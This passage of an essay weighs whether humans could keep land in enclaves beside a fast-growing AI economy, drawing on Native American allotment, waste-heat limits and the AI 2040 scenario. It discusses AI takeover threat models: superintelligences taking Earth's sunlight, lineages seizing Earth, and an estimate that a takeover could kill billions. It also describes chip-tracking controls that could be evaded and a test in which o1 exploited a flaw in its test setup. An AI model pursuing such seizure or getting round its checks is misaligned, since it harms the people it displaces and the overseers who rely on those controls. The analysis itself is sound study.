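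An enclave could have this problem even with a constant population, because each person would inherit smaller shares in more plots. Its total acreage would stay the same, but the land would become less and less useful to its owners. Trust status also didn't always outlast the first holder, since a 1902 law allowed heirs to sell inherited plots with federal approval.

### A treaty that Congress could override

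Some tribes had treaties that should have prevented the sale of surplus land without their consent. In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no later agreement to give up their common land would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892, federal commissioners produced an agreement to sell about two million acres for \$2 million. Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *American Constitutionalism* that the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache complained of fraud almost immediately.

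According to the later court opinion on FindLaw, 456 men signed, which was 81% of the 562 adult men the federal agent counted in the three tribes. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, disputed the agreement and sued the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Hitchcock. He also argued that the government was violating the Fifth Amendment, which forbids taking private property without fair compensation.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), holding that the consent clause could not materially limit Congress's authority over the care and protection of the tribes. It therefore made no difference whether enough men had signed. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) explains that Justice Edward White relied on an 1831 case that had described Native Americans as "wards" of the government. On this view, Congress was their guardian,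 and White wrote that judges could not "question or inquire into the motives" behind its decisions. Settlers had been moving onto the land since 1901, so even a victory would have come after settlement had begun.

The ruling is evidence against the idea that robbing one group makes every owner feel unsafe. The legal category of ward allowed Congress to take the land, and it also reassured everyone outside that category. A white farmer in Kansas could read the ruling without worrying about his own fields, because he was not a ward. In his interview with Guive Assadi, Daniel Filan thought AIs might draw a similar line around humans.

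EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that the Supreme Court has never overturned the decision, although later rulings have set constitutional limits on what Congress may do with tribal property. In 1980, for example, the Court upheld an award of compensation to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877, but the Sioux did not get the land back.

### What stopped the loss

Congress ended allotment with the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which extended the existing trusts indefinitely and allowed the government to return unsold surplus land to the tribes and buy more land for them. Owners of trust land generally can't sell it without federal approval, and states and counties can't charge property tax on it. The large losses stopped, and the United States now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals.

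Later events also suggest that trust status had helped tribes keep their land. From the 1950s, Congress ended its trust relationship with more than a hundred tribes and bands, and over a million acres lost their trust status. The Klamath of Oregon lost nearly all of their reservation, which had covered more than 800,000 acres, most of it forest.

Land that nobody could freely sell or tax was therefore more likely to stay in Native ownership than land held in ordinary title. Part of the difference may be due to the quality of the land, because settlers most wanted the best fields, and Project 1492 describes much of what remained in 1934 as having little economic value. But the Klamath forest was valuable, and its owners kept it until the trust ended.

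Korinek and Stiglitz's proposed human reservation, whose owners could not sell their land, would work much like a trust. Allotment suggests that a ban on sales can protect owners from buyers, and that a tax exemption can protect them from tax collectors. But neither stopped Congress from taking the 60 million surplus acres from the tribes, although that land had also been closed to ordinary buyers. An enclave's residents would need to know who could change its special status, and what those people or systems would gain by doing so.

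### Owners who sat in the legislature

British landed families lost their dominance over the same period but kept far more of their land. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares their decline with the future of humans who own capital beside an AI economy. Most of the growth in the Industrial Revolution went to factories, railways and new firms, even though landowners had seemed well placed to own whatever came next because they controlled both politics and the main source of wealth. Many of the new firms started with little outside money, so even investors who tried to buy a share of everything would have missed many of them.

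Beren argues that a small loss in each round of growth is enough to erode the old owners' share. If 1% of their share passes to newcomers each round, half of it is gone after 69 rounds. If half passes each round, less than 1% is left after seven. Beren expects human owners to lose control even sooner, because investors know much less about a firm than its managers do. People could still become much richer in absolute terms. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* uses the same comparison to illustrate a peaceful transition.

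Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about the history. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, and asked about the French royals and "the native american chiefs". A third pointed out that humans might do better than the aristocrats if their AIs were reliably loyal, since the AIs, as the new industrialists, would then work for the old owners.

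Land figures support the first reader, at least in Britain. Using an official survey of 1873, the historian Eric Evans writes that fewer than 14,000 families owned about 70% of Britain. The survey also showed that 4,000 lords and gentlemen owned half the land in England, according to Countryfile's *From the royal family to Danish billionaires*. ArtsJournal's *Dirty Little Secret* (2019) summarizes research by the writer Guy Shrubsole, who found that the aristocracy and gentry still own at least 30% of England. Another 17% is missing from the land register, and they probably inherited much of that too.

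These figures allow only a rough comparison because they cover different areas and define the landed class differently. If the 70% also applied to England, the families lost between a third and 57% of their share in almost 150 years, while the tribes lost 65% of theirs in 47 years. Many British families also sold by choice and kept the money.

British landowners held ordinary title, so they could sell their land and be taxed on it, but they also had political power. Most of the hundred largest landowners of the 1870s sat in the House of Lords, according to the New Statesman. After the First World War, according to The Spectator (1977), the government abolished local rates on farmland to relieve an agricultural depression. Families usually left the estate to the eldest son, which avoided the division among heirs that made so many allotments unusable, though death duties forced some families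 to sell.

The industrial economy also had little use for most of their fields. As Beren points out, a factory produces far more per acre than a farm, so industrialists could become rich without acquiring much land. Solar farms need a lot of land, so an enclave whose neighbours depended on sunlight would face more pressure to give up its fields than a Victorian duke did.

### How far the comparison holds

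In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that the treatment of Native Americans does not prove that a stronger society gains by taking everything. He says Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s hurt the United States, because other tribes no longer trusted its offers and fought harder. He thinks Jefferson's plan would have served the country better.

Allotment is a harder case for Assadi. It came when the tribes' armed resistance was nearly over, so breaking promises to them no longer carried much risk of war. It also resembled Jefferson's plan more than Jackson's, since it left owners with something and its supporters claimed it would help them. Even if AIs followed Assadi's reasoning and avoided total expropriation, an enclave could lose two thirds of its land. Assadi told Filan that humans who denied AIs all rights might eventually fight a war with them and "end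 up like the Cherokees", with less than they were owed.

Assadi thinks AIs would be more likely to respect human property if they joined human firms and legal systems gradually. Allotment isn't a direct test of this, because the tribes remained legally separate from the settlers even after generations of contact. It does suggest that a separate legal status can be dangerous, although one form of it, the trust, also kept buyers from acquiring the land and counties from taxing it.

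The tribes started from a much weaker position than humans would. The United States had conquered most of them and claimed authority over their land before it began dividing the reservations. Settlers could vote for the congressmen who opened the land to settlement, while most Native people were not citizens in 1887. Congress made all of them citizens in 1924, but some states kept reservation residents from voting until 1948 or later. Humans would begin with the votes, the courts and most of the property, as British landowners did. If AIs gained the vote and outnumbered humans, humans could end up in a position closer to that of the tribes.

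Moral argument may also have worked better because both sides were human. The Meriam Report, a government-commissioned study published in 1928, described the poverty that allotment had helped cause. John Collier, a longtime critic of the policy, became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1933. An AI lineage might not respond to such evidence. Moral concern helped stop the loss of land, but it had also contributed to it, because many of the reformers who promoted allotment in the 1880s believed they were helping Native people.

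Restoring the tribes' protection in 1934 also required relatively little sacrifice, because their neighbours had little use for more farmland. Crop prices had collapsed in the Great Depression, and the federal government was paying farmers to leave fields unplanted.

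## Waste heat, sunlight and the limits of growth

An enclave's AI neighbours might stop pressing for land, as the tribes' neighbours did, because they could no longer grow or had found much larger resources elsewhere. A population that keeps doubling on Earth will soon reach a physical limit, which may be heat rather than land.

### How far energy use can grow on Earth

Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and radiates about as much back to space. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, a six-thousandth of the sunlight absorbed, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about six years, since 1% is sixty times today's use and six doublings are a 64-fold increase.

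To estimate the warming, let $q$ be waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. Earth then has to get rid of $1+q$ times as much heat as before. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth warms from $T_0$ to a temperature $T$ at which

$$\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^4 = 1+q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T - T_0 = T_0\left[(1+q)^{1/4} - 1\right] \approx \frac{q\,T_0}{4}.$$

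Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would therefore raise it by about 0.7°C.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the same formula to estimate how long a planet with a growing industry can stay habitable. They compared the formula's result of 0.36°C of warming from waste heat with detailed climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100, which gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. They expect the formula to underestimate warming in general because it leaves out further changes to the climate that might add to the warming.

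Waste heat hardly matters yet. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Six doublings would make the two about equal, and it would take only a few more to reach the levels of warming that they treat as dangerous:

| Warming | Waste heat as share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Years at 2% growth |
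|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 5.9 | 207 |
| 6°C | 8.6% | 9.0 | 315 |
| 12°C | 18% | 10.1 | 352 |
| 42°C | 72% | 12.1 | 423 |

Some ecological models suggest that rapid warming of 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could begin to lose its water to space. If energy use grows by 2% a year, as it has on average since the start of the industrial era, these temperatures are centuries away. If it doubles every year, only three years separate the first row from the second.

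The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle. Oceans take decades to warm, so measured temperatures would lag far behind such fast growth, and people might not notice the warming until industry had already built far too much. Machines would also have less reason than people to stop building, because another 12°C would mean a larger cooling bill for a data centre, whereas farmers would have to work outdoors in the heat.

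### Panels, reactors and sunshades

How much an industry warms the planet depends on its energy source. Nuclear reactors and coal fires add to the heat from the Sun. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and adds heat only because it reflects less than the ground or clouds would have. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight arrive and Earth would have reflected 30. A perfectly black panel absorbs all 100, so it adds 30 watts of heat. If it could turn all the light into electricity, it would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. At a more realistic efficiency of 20%, it would add 1.5 watts. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

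Solar power would therefore be better for the enclave's climate than nuclear power, but worse for its farming. Reactors need little land but heat everyone's air, while solar panels compete with crops for land unless their owners put them in deserts or at sea. Solar power also has a limit, since by the formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C.

Balbi and Lingam mention that an industrial society could offset its waste heat by reducing the sunlight that reaches the planet, for instance with reflective particles in the air or shades in space. To cancel waste heat equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight, it would have to block about a tenth of the light. The enclave would then keep its temperature, but its crops would permanently get less sunlight.

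### Why industry might leave

Carl Shulman expects growth to run into these limits quickly. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he argues that an economy of robots and AI systems could double every few months, because the supply of human workers would no longer limit its growth. The best solar panels already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and he expects better technology to shorten this to about a month.

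Shulman estimates that such an economy could harvest 5 to 10% of the $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. That would give every living person more than a million watts, enough for 50,000 AI minds as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. He describes this as close to the maximum energy use that Earth can sustain. An enclave might disagree, because by the formula above, the same energy from reactors would warm the planet by about 6 to 11°C. Ideal solar panels would warm it by 2 to 3.5°C, and real ones by more.

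The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy as Earth, and room to get rid of the heat. Wiblin and Harris conclude that the heat limit would eventually create pressure to move industry off the planet. Computer chips have little need to be on Earth, since they could orbit the Sun and send back only their results, such as designs for new drugs. Collecting the energy in space and beaming it down would not help, because it would still turn into heat on Earth.

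A firm's waste heat mostly harms others. A firm that uses a thousandth of the world's energy gets all the profit from its next reactor, while the warming affects everyone. It will leave Earth if space is cheaper or if it has to pay for its heat, but not merely because the planet is too hot. Governments could cap waste heat, much as the AI 2040 scenario sets growth limits by treaty. A cap at 1% of absorbed sunlight would still allow sixty times today's energy use. Such a cap could be as valuable to an enclave as the title to its land.

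Moving to space would give the machine economy about 31 more doublings, since $2^{31}$ is roughly two billion. At one doubling a year, an economy starting from today's energy use would need all the Sun's light after about 44 years. The enclave's neighbours would then compete for the sunlight that falls on Earth.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

People who are relaxed about powerful AI sometimes point out how small Earth is. Seen from the Sun, it covers only a tiny fraction of the sky. With an Earth radius $R$ of 6,400 km and a distance $d$ of 150 million km, the fraction is

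$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}.$$

If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that light still reached Earth would reduce the energy they could collect by less than a billionth. Without the gap, Earth might still receive plenty of energy as infrared radiation from the collectors' waste heat, but plants can't grow on infrared.

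Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered this argument in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion fortune is \$77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger \$77, but that gives him no reason to do it, and the stranger would be foolish to count on it. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on randomly chosen things at \$77 each, he could pay for fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

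Humans might try to buy sunlight from AIs, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for \$77. The sale would work only if Arnault wanted the biscuit that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Like Korinek, Yudkowsky thinks comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could probably produce more with Earth's sunlight than humans could. People stopped keeping most working horses after cars arrived, because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. This is a strong objection to relying on trade alone, but it doesn't address Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their own.

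Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He says that a company whose AI ran off into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody would regard it as a failure and build another. His example of a more profitable kind of system is OpenAI's o1, which in one security test had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found another mistake in the test setup, used it to start the program, and made it output the secret. This shows persistence on a task that people had set. The claim that an AI would want all of a star's light goes much further, though if many AI lineages were competing, only a few would need to want it for the argument to hold.

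His figure covers only sunlight. Earth is also a source of metal and rock, with about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets. For AI lineages short of building material, sparing Earth could mean giving up a share of what they own over four million times as large as sparing its light would.

### A very slight regard for humans

If sparing humans takes so few resources, though, an AI would not have to care about them very much to do it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI (Soares, 2023). People care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. Christiano thinks AI systems may well end up with some of this regard, and that a trillionth of the universe's resources could be enough to let humans carry on with their lives. Even so, he put the chance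 that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

Soares calls this kind of regard "pseudokindness" to distinguish it from the warmer things people mean by kindness. He agrees that an AI might well give humans a good future if it spent a trillionth of its resources on pseudokindness in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would spend them that way. He might satisfy the wishes of every fish if it cost \$5, but he would rather spend the money on helping fish grow into beings that understood friendship, which the fish might not want. Christiano replies that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else or leave the creatures alone.

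Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, expects such regard to change as a mind reflects on it. An AI might conclude that it has no reason to favour existing humans over better versions it could create. Another commenter likes chickens and wishes them well, but would not mind a future without any. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, adds that an AI with a trillionth of a wish to respect people might also have a trillionth of a wish to watch its enemies suffer.

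A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, nearly twenty times what humanity uses now but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on 800 billion watts. An AI that cared slightly about human lives but not about human territory could move everyone into a well-lit habitat and take the planet. An enclave therefore needs the AI to care about what people want, as Christiano describes, since most would presumably want to stay on Earth.

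### How weakly selection punishes restraint

One might fear that competition would eliminate even this slight regard, since lineages that spare Earth grow more slowly than lineages that don't. But the difference is extremely small. If a lineage gives up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its growth rate $r$, then after a time $t$ its size relative to an otherwise identical rival is

$$e^{-\varepsilon r t}.$$

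The lineage that spares Earth's light falls behind its rival by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, when $rt = 1/\varepsilon$. Here $rt$ counts e-foldings, periods in which the rival grows by that same factor. With $\varepsilon = 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$, this takes about 2.2 billion e-foldings. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so a population that began as one atom would have used all of them after 184 e-foldings. By then the sparing lineage would be smaller than its rival by less than one part in ten million.

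Other kinds of restraint cost more:

| What the lineage leaves alone | Growth it gives up | E-foldings until it is behind by a factor of $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, when it could use the whole Sun's | $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 2.2 billion |
| Earth's matter, when it could use all the planets' | 0.2% | 500 |
| A tenth of the Earth, when it is confined to Earth | 10% | 10 |

Selection pressure on an enclave would therefore be strongest in the early years, before industry leaves the planet. Over nine doublings of energy use (about 6.2 e-foldings), a lineage that gave up 10% of its growth would end up a little over half the size of its rival. If the enclave lasted until most industry was in space, the pressure from slower growth would almost vanish.

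The calculation compares two lineages, but a single lineage could darken Earth by putting its collectors in the wrong place, even if all the others held back. That lineage might also increase its energy supply by much more than a billionth. If a billion lineages shared the Sun's output equally, taking Earth's sunlight would add about 45% to one lineage's supply. With so many lineages, restraint by most of them is not enough, and somebody has to guard Earth's sunlight.

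Guarding Earth's sunlight could also take little income. If the guards cost a thousand times as much as the light is worth, a lineage with 1% of the solar system's income could pay for all of them with 0.0045% of its income. It would take about 22,000 e-foldings of growth to fall behind by a factor of $e$. Theft would be hard to hide, because everyone on Earth would see the Sun dim. A single guardian that was strong enough and cared slightly about humans could protect the enclave even if every other lineage was indifferent. Selection would not eliminate such a guardian if it already existed, but would not produce one either.

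### A frontier that grows too slowly

Neighbours who needed more than one Sun could look to other stars. But as Bostrom noted, even colonists who spread at the speed of light gain territory too slowly for a population that keeps doubling. The volume $V$ that they have reached after $t$ years is proportional to $t^3$, so its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}.$$

Territory that expands at the speed of light grows by 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. An economy that doubles its energy use every year would need the output of about 15,000 stars fourteen years after it began using all of the Sun's. There are roughly that many stars within a hundred light years, but reaching them all would take at least a century. Better technology could get more out of each watt for a while, as Moravec suggested when he wrote about the shrinking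 frontier, but the energy supply could not grow as fast as demand.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks which colonists would do best on such a frontier. He imagines them sending out "seeds", ships that each try to settle an "oasis" such as a star. A seed that finds a free oasis grows a colony there, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before arriving, so it goes to whoever gets there first. The colonists have varied aims, and the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which of them are at the front.

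Let $x$ be the distance that a seed travels, $T$ the time from one colony to the next, and $G$ the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip. Hanson shows that the colonists at the leading edge must behave as if they were solving

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad G \geq 1.$$

Suppose that one seed in twenty survives. A colony that grows long enough to launch a hundred seeds will found five new colonies on average, while one that launches twenty seeds sooner will found one. The second type barely replaces itself, but it spreads faster. If each trip covers ten light years at half the speed of light, the flight takes twenty years. Colonists who then stay for ten years advance at a third of the speed of light, while those who stay for twenty advance at a quarter. After a thousand light years, the faster colonists are a thousand years ahead, so they take every free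 star. They spend whatever they could have saved or enjoyed on speed, which is what "burning" in the title refers to.

This outcome requires many generations. According to *Space races*, which discusses how fast a civilization could settle the universe, colonists who travel very long distances in a single trip need few generations and limited resources, so internal competition may lead them to different strategies. In Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate only locally, as animals do, evolutionary selection has much more influence on what they become.

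In Hanson's model, colonists who care about speed move on, and stragglers hurry to catch up. Hanson therefore expects large quiet regions behind the frontier, with unused resources and "lone oases like ours", and suggests that a wave of colonists may already have passed us. If so, an enclave might survive because its neighbours had gone elsewhere.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, Hanson finds that, in at least some versions of the model, colonists do best to wait until growth at home has slowed before they launch any seeds. The enclave is at home, so its neighbours could use up much of what is near them, including Earth, before they leave. Second, some of them might stay. Wei Dai asked Hanson in 1998 whether the pressure for speed applied only at the borders, so that the interior might remain relatively untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson,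 1998) that he doubted it would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model.

Property is much easier to protect at home than on the frontier. In another message to the same discussion, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the wave rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Guarding Earth requires no chase, since the guards can already be there and light from the Sun arrives in eight minutes.

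### When growth stops

These limits might end growth and leave everyone with settled holdings, or they might lead rivals that can no longer expand outwards to seize whatever lies behind them.

Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who expected only civilizations that gave up material growth to survive its limits, so that the galaxy would fill with stable and highly ethical societies. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their own weapons. Hanson regards these views as intuitions about society from astronomers, whose expertise lies elsewhere. Balbi and Lingam are more cautious, listing an end to growth as one possible outcome alongside extinction and a move into space. An end to growth would at least stop the warming, but it would not by itself determine who owned the fields.

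The end of growth would strengthen some incentives to fight and weaken others. While an economy doubles every year, a lineage that stops growing for a month to fight ends up about 6% smaller than rivals that kept growing. When nobody is growing, a lineage that fights for a month loses only what the fighting uses up or destroys, which is a reason to expect more fighting once growth ends.

On the other hand, owners in an economy without growth would probably be more patient, since they would have few profitable alternatives to waiting for distant income. Patience makes secure property more valuable, which strengthens Assadi's argument. A yearly 1% risk of losing an asset would lower its value by a sixth if owners discounted the future at 5%, but by ten elevenths if they discounted it at 0.1%. At the lower rate, seizing an enclave with 0.1% of the world's wealth would leave the other owners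 worse off as a group if it raised their yearly risk of loss by just over one in a million. At 5%, the risk would have to rise by about 1 in 20,000.

That deterrent works best on large owners, and owners might not stay large once growth ends. If copying remained unrestricted, populations could keep doubling after resources had stopped growing, leaving each copy with less. Suppose one lineage owned all the Sun's light and divided it equally among its copies. After 31 doublings, each copy would receive about as much light as falls on Earth, and could double its income by taking Earth's sunlight. Holdings would stabilize only if owners limited their copying, or if the copies kept acting as one, as Shulman's superorganisms would.

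## A planned preserve: the AI 2040 scenario

Governments could agree to limit growth long before it reaches a physical ceiling. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that describes how the United States and China might do this. In it, people keep nearly all of the Earth's surface while a robot economy grows beside them. The team expects superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal, and in Plan A the two governments delay it until 2040. The team calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they really would.

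### Three kinds of territory

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes the scenario's description of a world divided by 2036 into three kinds of territory. Robots work in special economic zones, where a strip mine like an artificial Grand Canyon lies next to a city-sized factory with no people in it. Arcologies, which are dense new towers of homes and shops, stand in natural surroundings near beaches and existing cities. Everything else, about 99% of the world, is historic and nature preserve, including Paris and New York, which look much as they did in 2025 but have more tourists. People who stay where they are would therefore live in an enclave that covers most of the planet. In the scenario, the robot economy is also moving most of its activity into space to protect the Earth's environment and historic places.

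One percent of the world's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Mongolia. At average population density, around 80 million people would live there, but planners would presumably choose emptier places for the mines.

The preserves are largely a by-product of arms control. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, America's would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, and America could easily crush China. Someone might also use the technology that cures cancer to make biological weapons. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties can monitor. Alexander mentions as a bonus that nobody gets a 200-storey factory in their backyard. Residents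 of the preserves benefit from a boundary that exists mainly because two great powers distrust each other, and they might lose it if that distrust faded or the deal collapsed.

### Growth under a cap

The limits still allow very fast growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give a growth rate of about 85% a year by 2032–33 and a ceiling of one doubling a year. According to a footnote in the scenario, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. AI systems stop getting smarter in the mid-2030s, at a level above top human experts, but their number keeps doubling once or twice a year.

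The governments enforce the ceiling with tradable permits for robots and computing power. In the scenario's 2032, the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and each robot permit costs around \$200,000. In Korinek and Stiglitz's terms, the treaty has created a new fixed factor, and the permit price is the rent on it. At that price, 80 million permits would be worth \$16 trillion, or about \$46,000 for every American. Whoever issues the permits can collect this rent without taxing land.

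A "citizen's dividend" supports people without work, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. According to Alexander, the dividend starts at \$25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches \$1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for extreme deflation. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubled annually would only quadruple. Most of the increase must therefore come from something other than growth in output, perhaps from the way the figures value computing power, to which the governments peg the dividend. Korinek's warning about pensions applies here, because the dividend's value to a household depends on how much food and housing it buys.

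### What the plan protects against

The zoning rule would hold down the price of food and housing. If nobody may build a data centre or a solar plant for robots on 99% of the land, machines can't bid for it, however productive they become. The cap on robots also makes permits scarcer than sites. People who had become 200 times as rich would still bid up the prices of the most attractive houses and beaches.

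Zoning would also protect owners from a land tax that rises with what solar companies would pay. Solar companies have little reason to bid on land where they may not build, so the tax on the \$300,000 farm in the earlier example stays near \$3,000. This seems more durable than a special tax exemption, since the treasury isn't visibly giving up millions of dollars a year for one owner. But the land's value to solar companies would return as soon as a government considered moving the boundary.

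The plan guards against seizure by keeping track of the chips. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can watch the other. Rodriguez and Cox report that each country regulates its own companies while the rest verify, with no global regulator. Companies must also publish their methods for training AI. Humans would then have something close to a breeder's control over AI lineages, because nobody could openly train a powerful new AI outside a monitored data centre.

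If the deal breaks down, each side is supposed to lose its new computing power. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest, quotes the plan as having China build its new data centres in Canada, where America could quickly seize them, and America build its own in Mongolia, within China's reach. Each owner would destroy its machines rather than let its rival take them. Kyle Corbitt, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if their country was chosen because it is a soft target.

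Pollution and heat are harder to keep inside a zone. Inspectors could stop a factory from poisoning a river. But if energy use rose 200-fold along with output, and the energy came from reactors, waste heat would warm the preserves by more than 2°C. To avoid this, the plan would have to rely on the move into space.

### Upkeep, departures and hold-outs

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* considers two ways that conservation on this scale could have come about. Protected areas now cover about 18% of the world, and countries are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. People may drift away because there is no work left at home and their dividend goes further in an arcology. But empty houses rot, and even Yosemite needs people to maintain its paths and monitor its wildlife. The alternative is a negotiated scheme for deciding which places to preserve and whom to move. According to the post, this might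 be as large an undertaking as Plan A itself, and there is no obvious organization to run it. If the decision were left to the market, the richest communities would probably get themselves preserved.

A commenter replies that AI can do the upkeep, and that if it can't, the transition hasn't gone far enough for the problem to be urgent. The post gives three reasons to doubt this: much local knowledge isn't in digital form, many communities would resist outsiders, and robots would be in demand elsewhere. At \$200,000 per permit, few robots would be used to repair old churches. A shortage of human labour is a weaker objection, since 92% of Americans would have no paid job and some would surely enjoy the work. The post also mentions human labour, but raises the question of whether people would then be paid to live as they ordinarily had only a couple of years earlier.

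Population loss matters more to an enclave than unrepaired roofs. Families will leave a town on their own once its shops and school have closed. If most did, the land would still be off limits to industry, but few voters would live there to object to a proposed mine.

The scenario mentions a relative who received a huge payment for land in the way of a zone. One question in the post is what happens to owners who refuse to sell. Since the zones need so little of the surface, planners could often build around them. They would have less choice if the land held a rare ore deposit, and the usual remedy, compulsory purchase, would give the owner money but no right to stay.

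Another commenter suggests that existing zoning already makes inhabited regions into preserves, at least compared with the fast-developing zones and arcologies. The post's author finds this contradictory. The scenario places arcologies far enough from cities that zoning can't block them, so the plan relies on strong rules in one place while rewarding developers for avoiding such rules in another. Developers who build where a rule doesn't apply aren't breaking it, and they may even take pressure off the old cities. But the companies in the zones would grow rich under loose rules, and when they ran out of room they would have the money and the motive to get the boundary moved.

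### Is one percent enough?

A commenter on the post expects advanced AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably between 0.0001% and 0.1%. On this view, machines may run short of minerals, energy or equipment, but land won't become scarce, at least while humans still make the decisions.

That is plausible for factories and data centres, which can be built upwards, but less so for solar power. If panels covered 1% of the world's land and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would supply about 60 terawatts, three times what humanity uses now. An economy 200 times as large would need far more, unless it became vastly more efficient. It could use reactors, panels at sea or power stations in space, but the boundary on land would then depend on energy from elsewhere.

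As with Hanson's em cities, a small percentage would not stay small for long. If the zones covered 1% of the land in 2036 and their area doubled every year with the economy, they would cover all of it before 2043. Starting from a ten-thousandth of that area would delay this by only about thirteen years. The estimate of under 1% is therefore good reason to think people could keep their land through the 2030s, but not that they could keep it after decades of further doubling on Earth.

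### After superintelligence

Under the plan, humans would hand over some control in about 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, meaning that their goals match what people want. Alexander calls this control the "sovereignty layer". It includes the final say over nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse to help with a coup. Human leaders would keep the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. The arrangement resembles Bostrom's singleton, although several countries' AIs might bargain among themselves.

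Land-use rules would presumably belong to the policy layer. If so, the AIs would protect the preserves from an armed takeover but let human governments rezone them. A future parliament could turn a preserved valley into an industrial zone by majority vote, as Congress once opened Native American reservations to settlers.

The preserve then depends on the AIs really being aligned. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks that humans and AIs working on the problem together would probably settle on wrong answers. He sees some hope that the attempt would produce enough evidence to persuade governments to shut down AI development. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors see a 5 to 20% chance that governments adopt it or something like it. Together these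 figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

If alignment remained unsolved, the plan would allow the pause in AI abilities to continue indefinitely, but the economy would keep growing. Ten more years at one doubling a year would make it a thousand times larger, so the treaty would need a lower ceiling or have to send nearly all new industry off the planet. The pause would also become harder to maintain. Alexander says a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed before then, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, unless the planned destruction worked.

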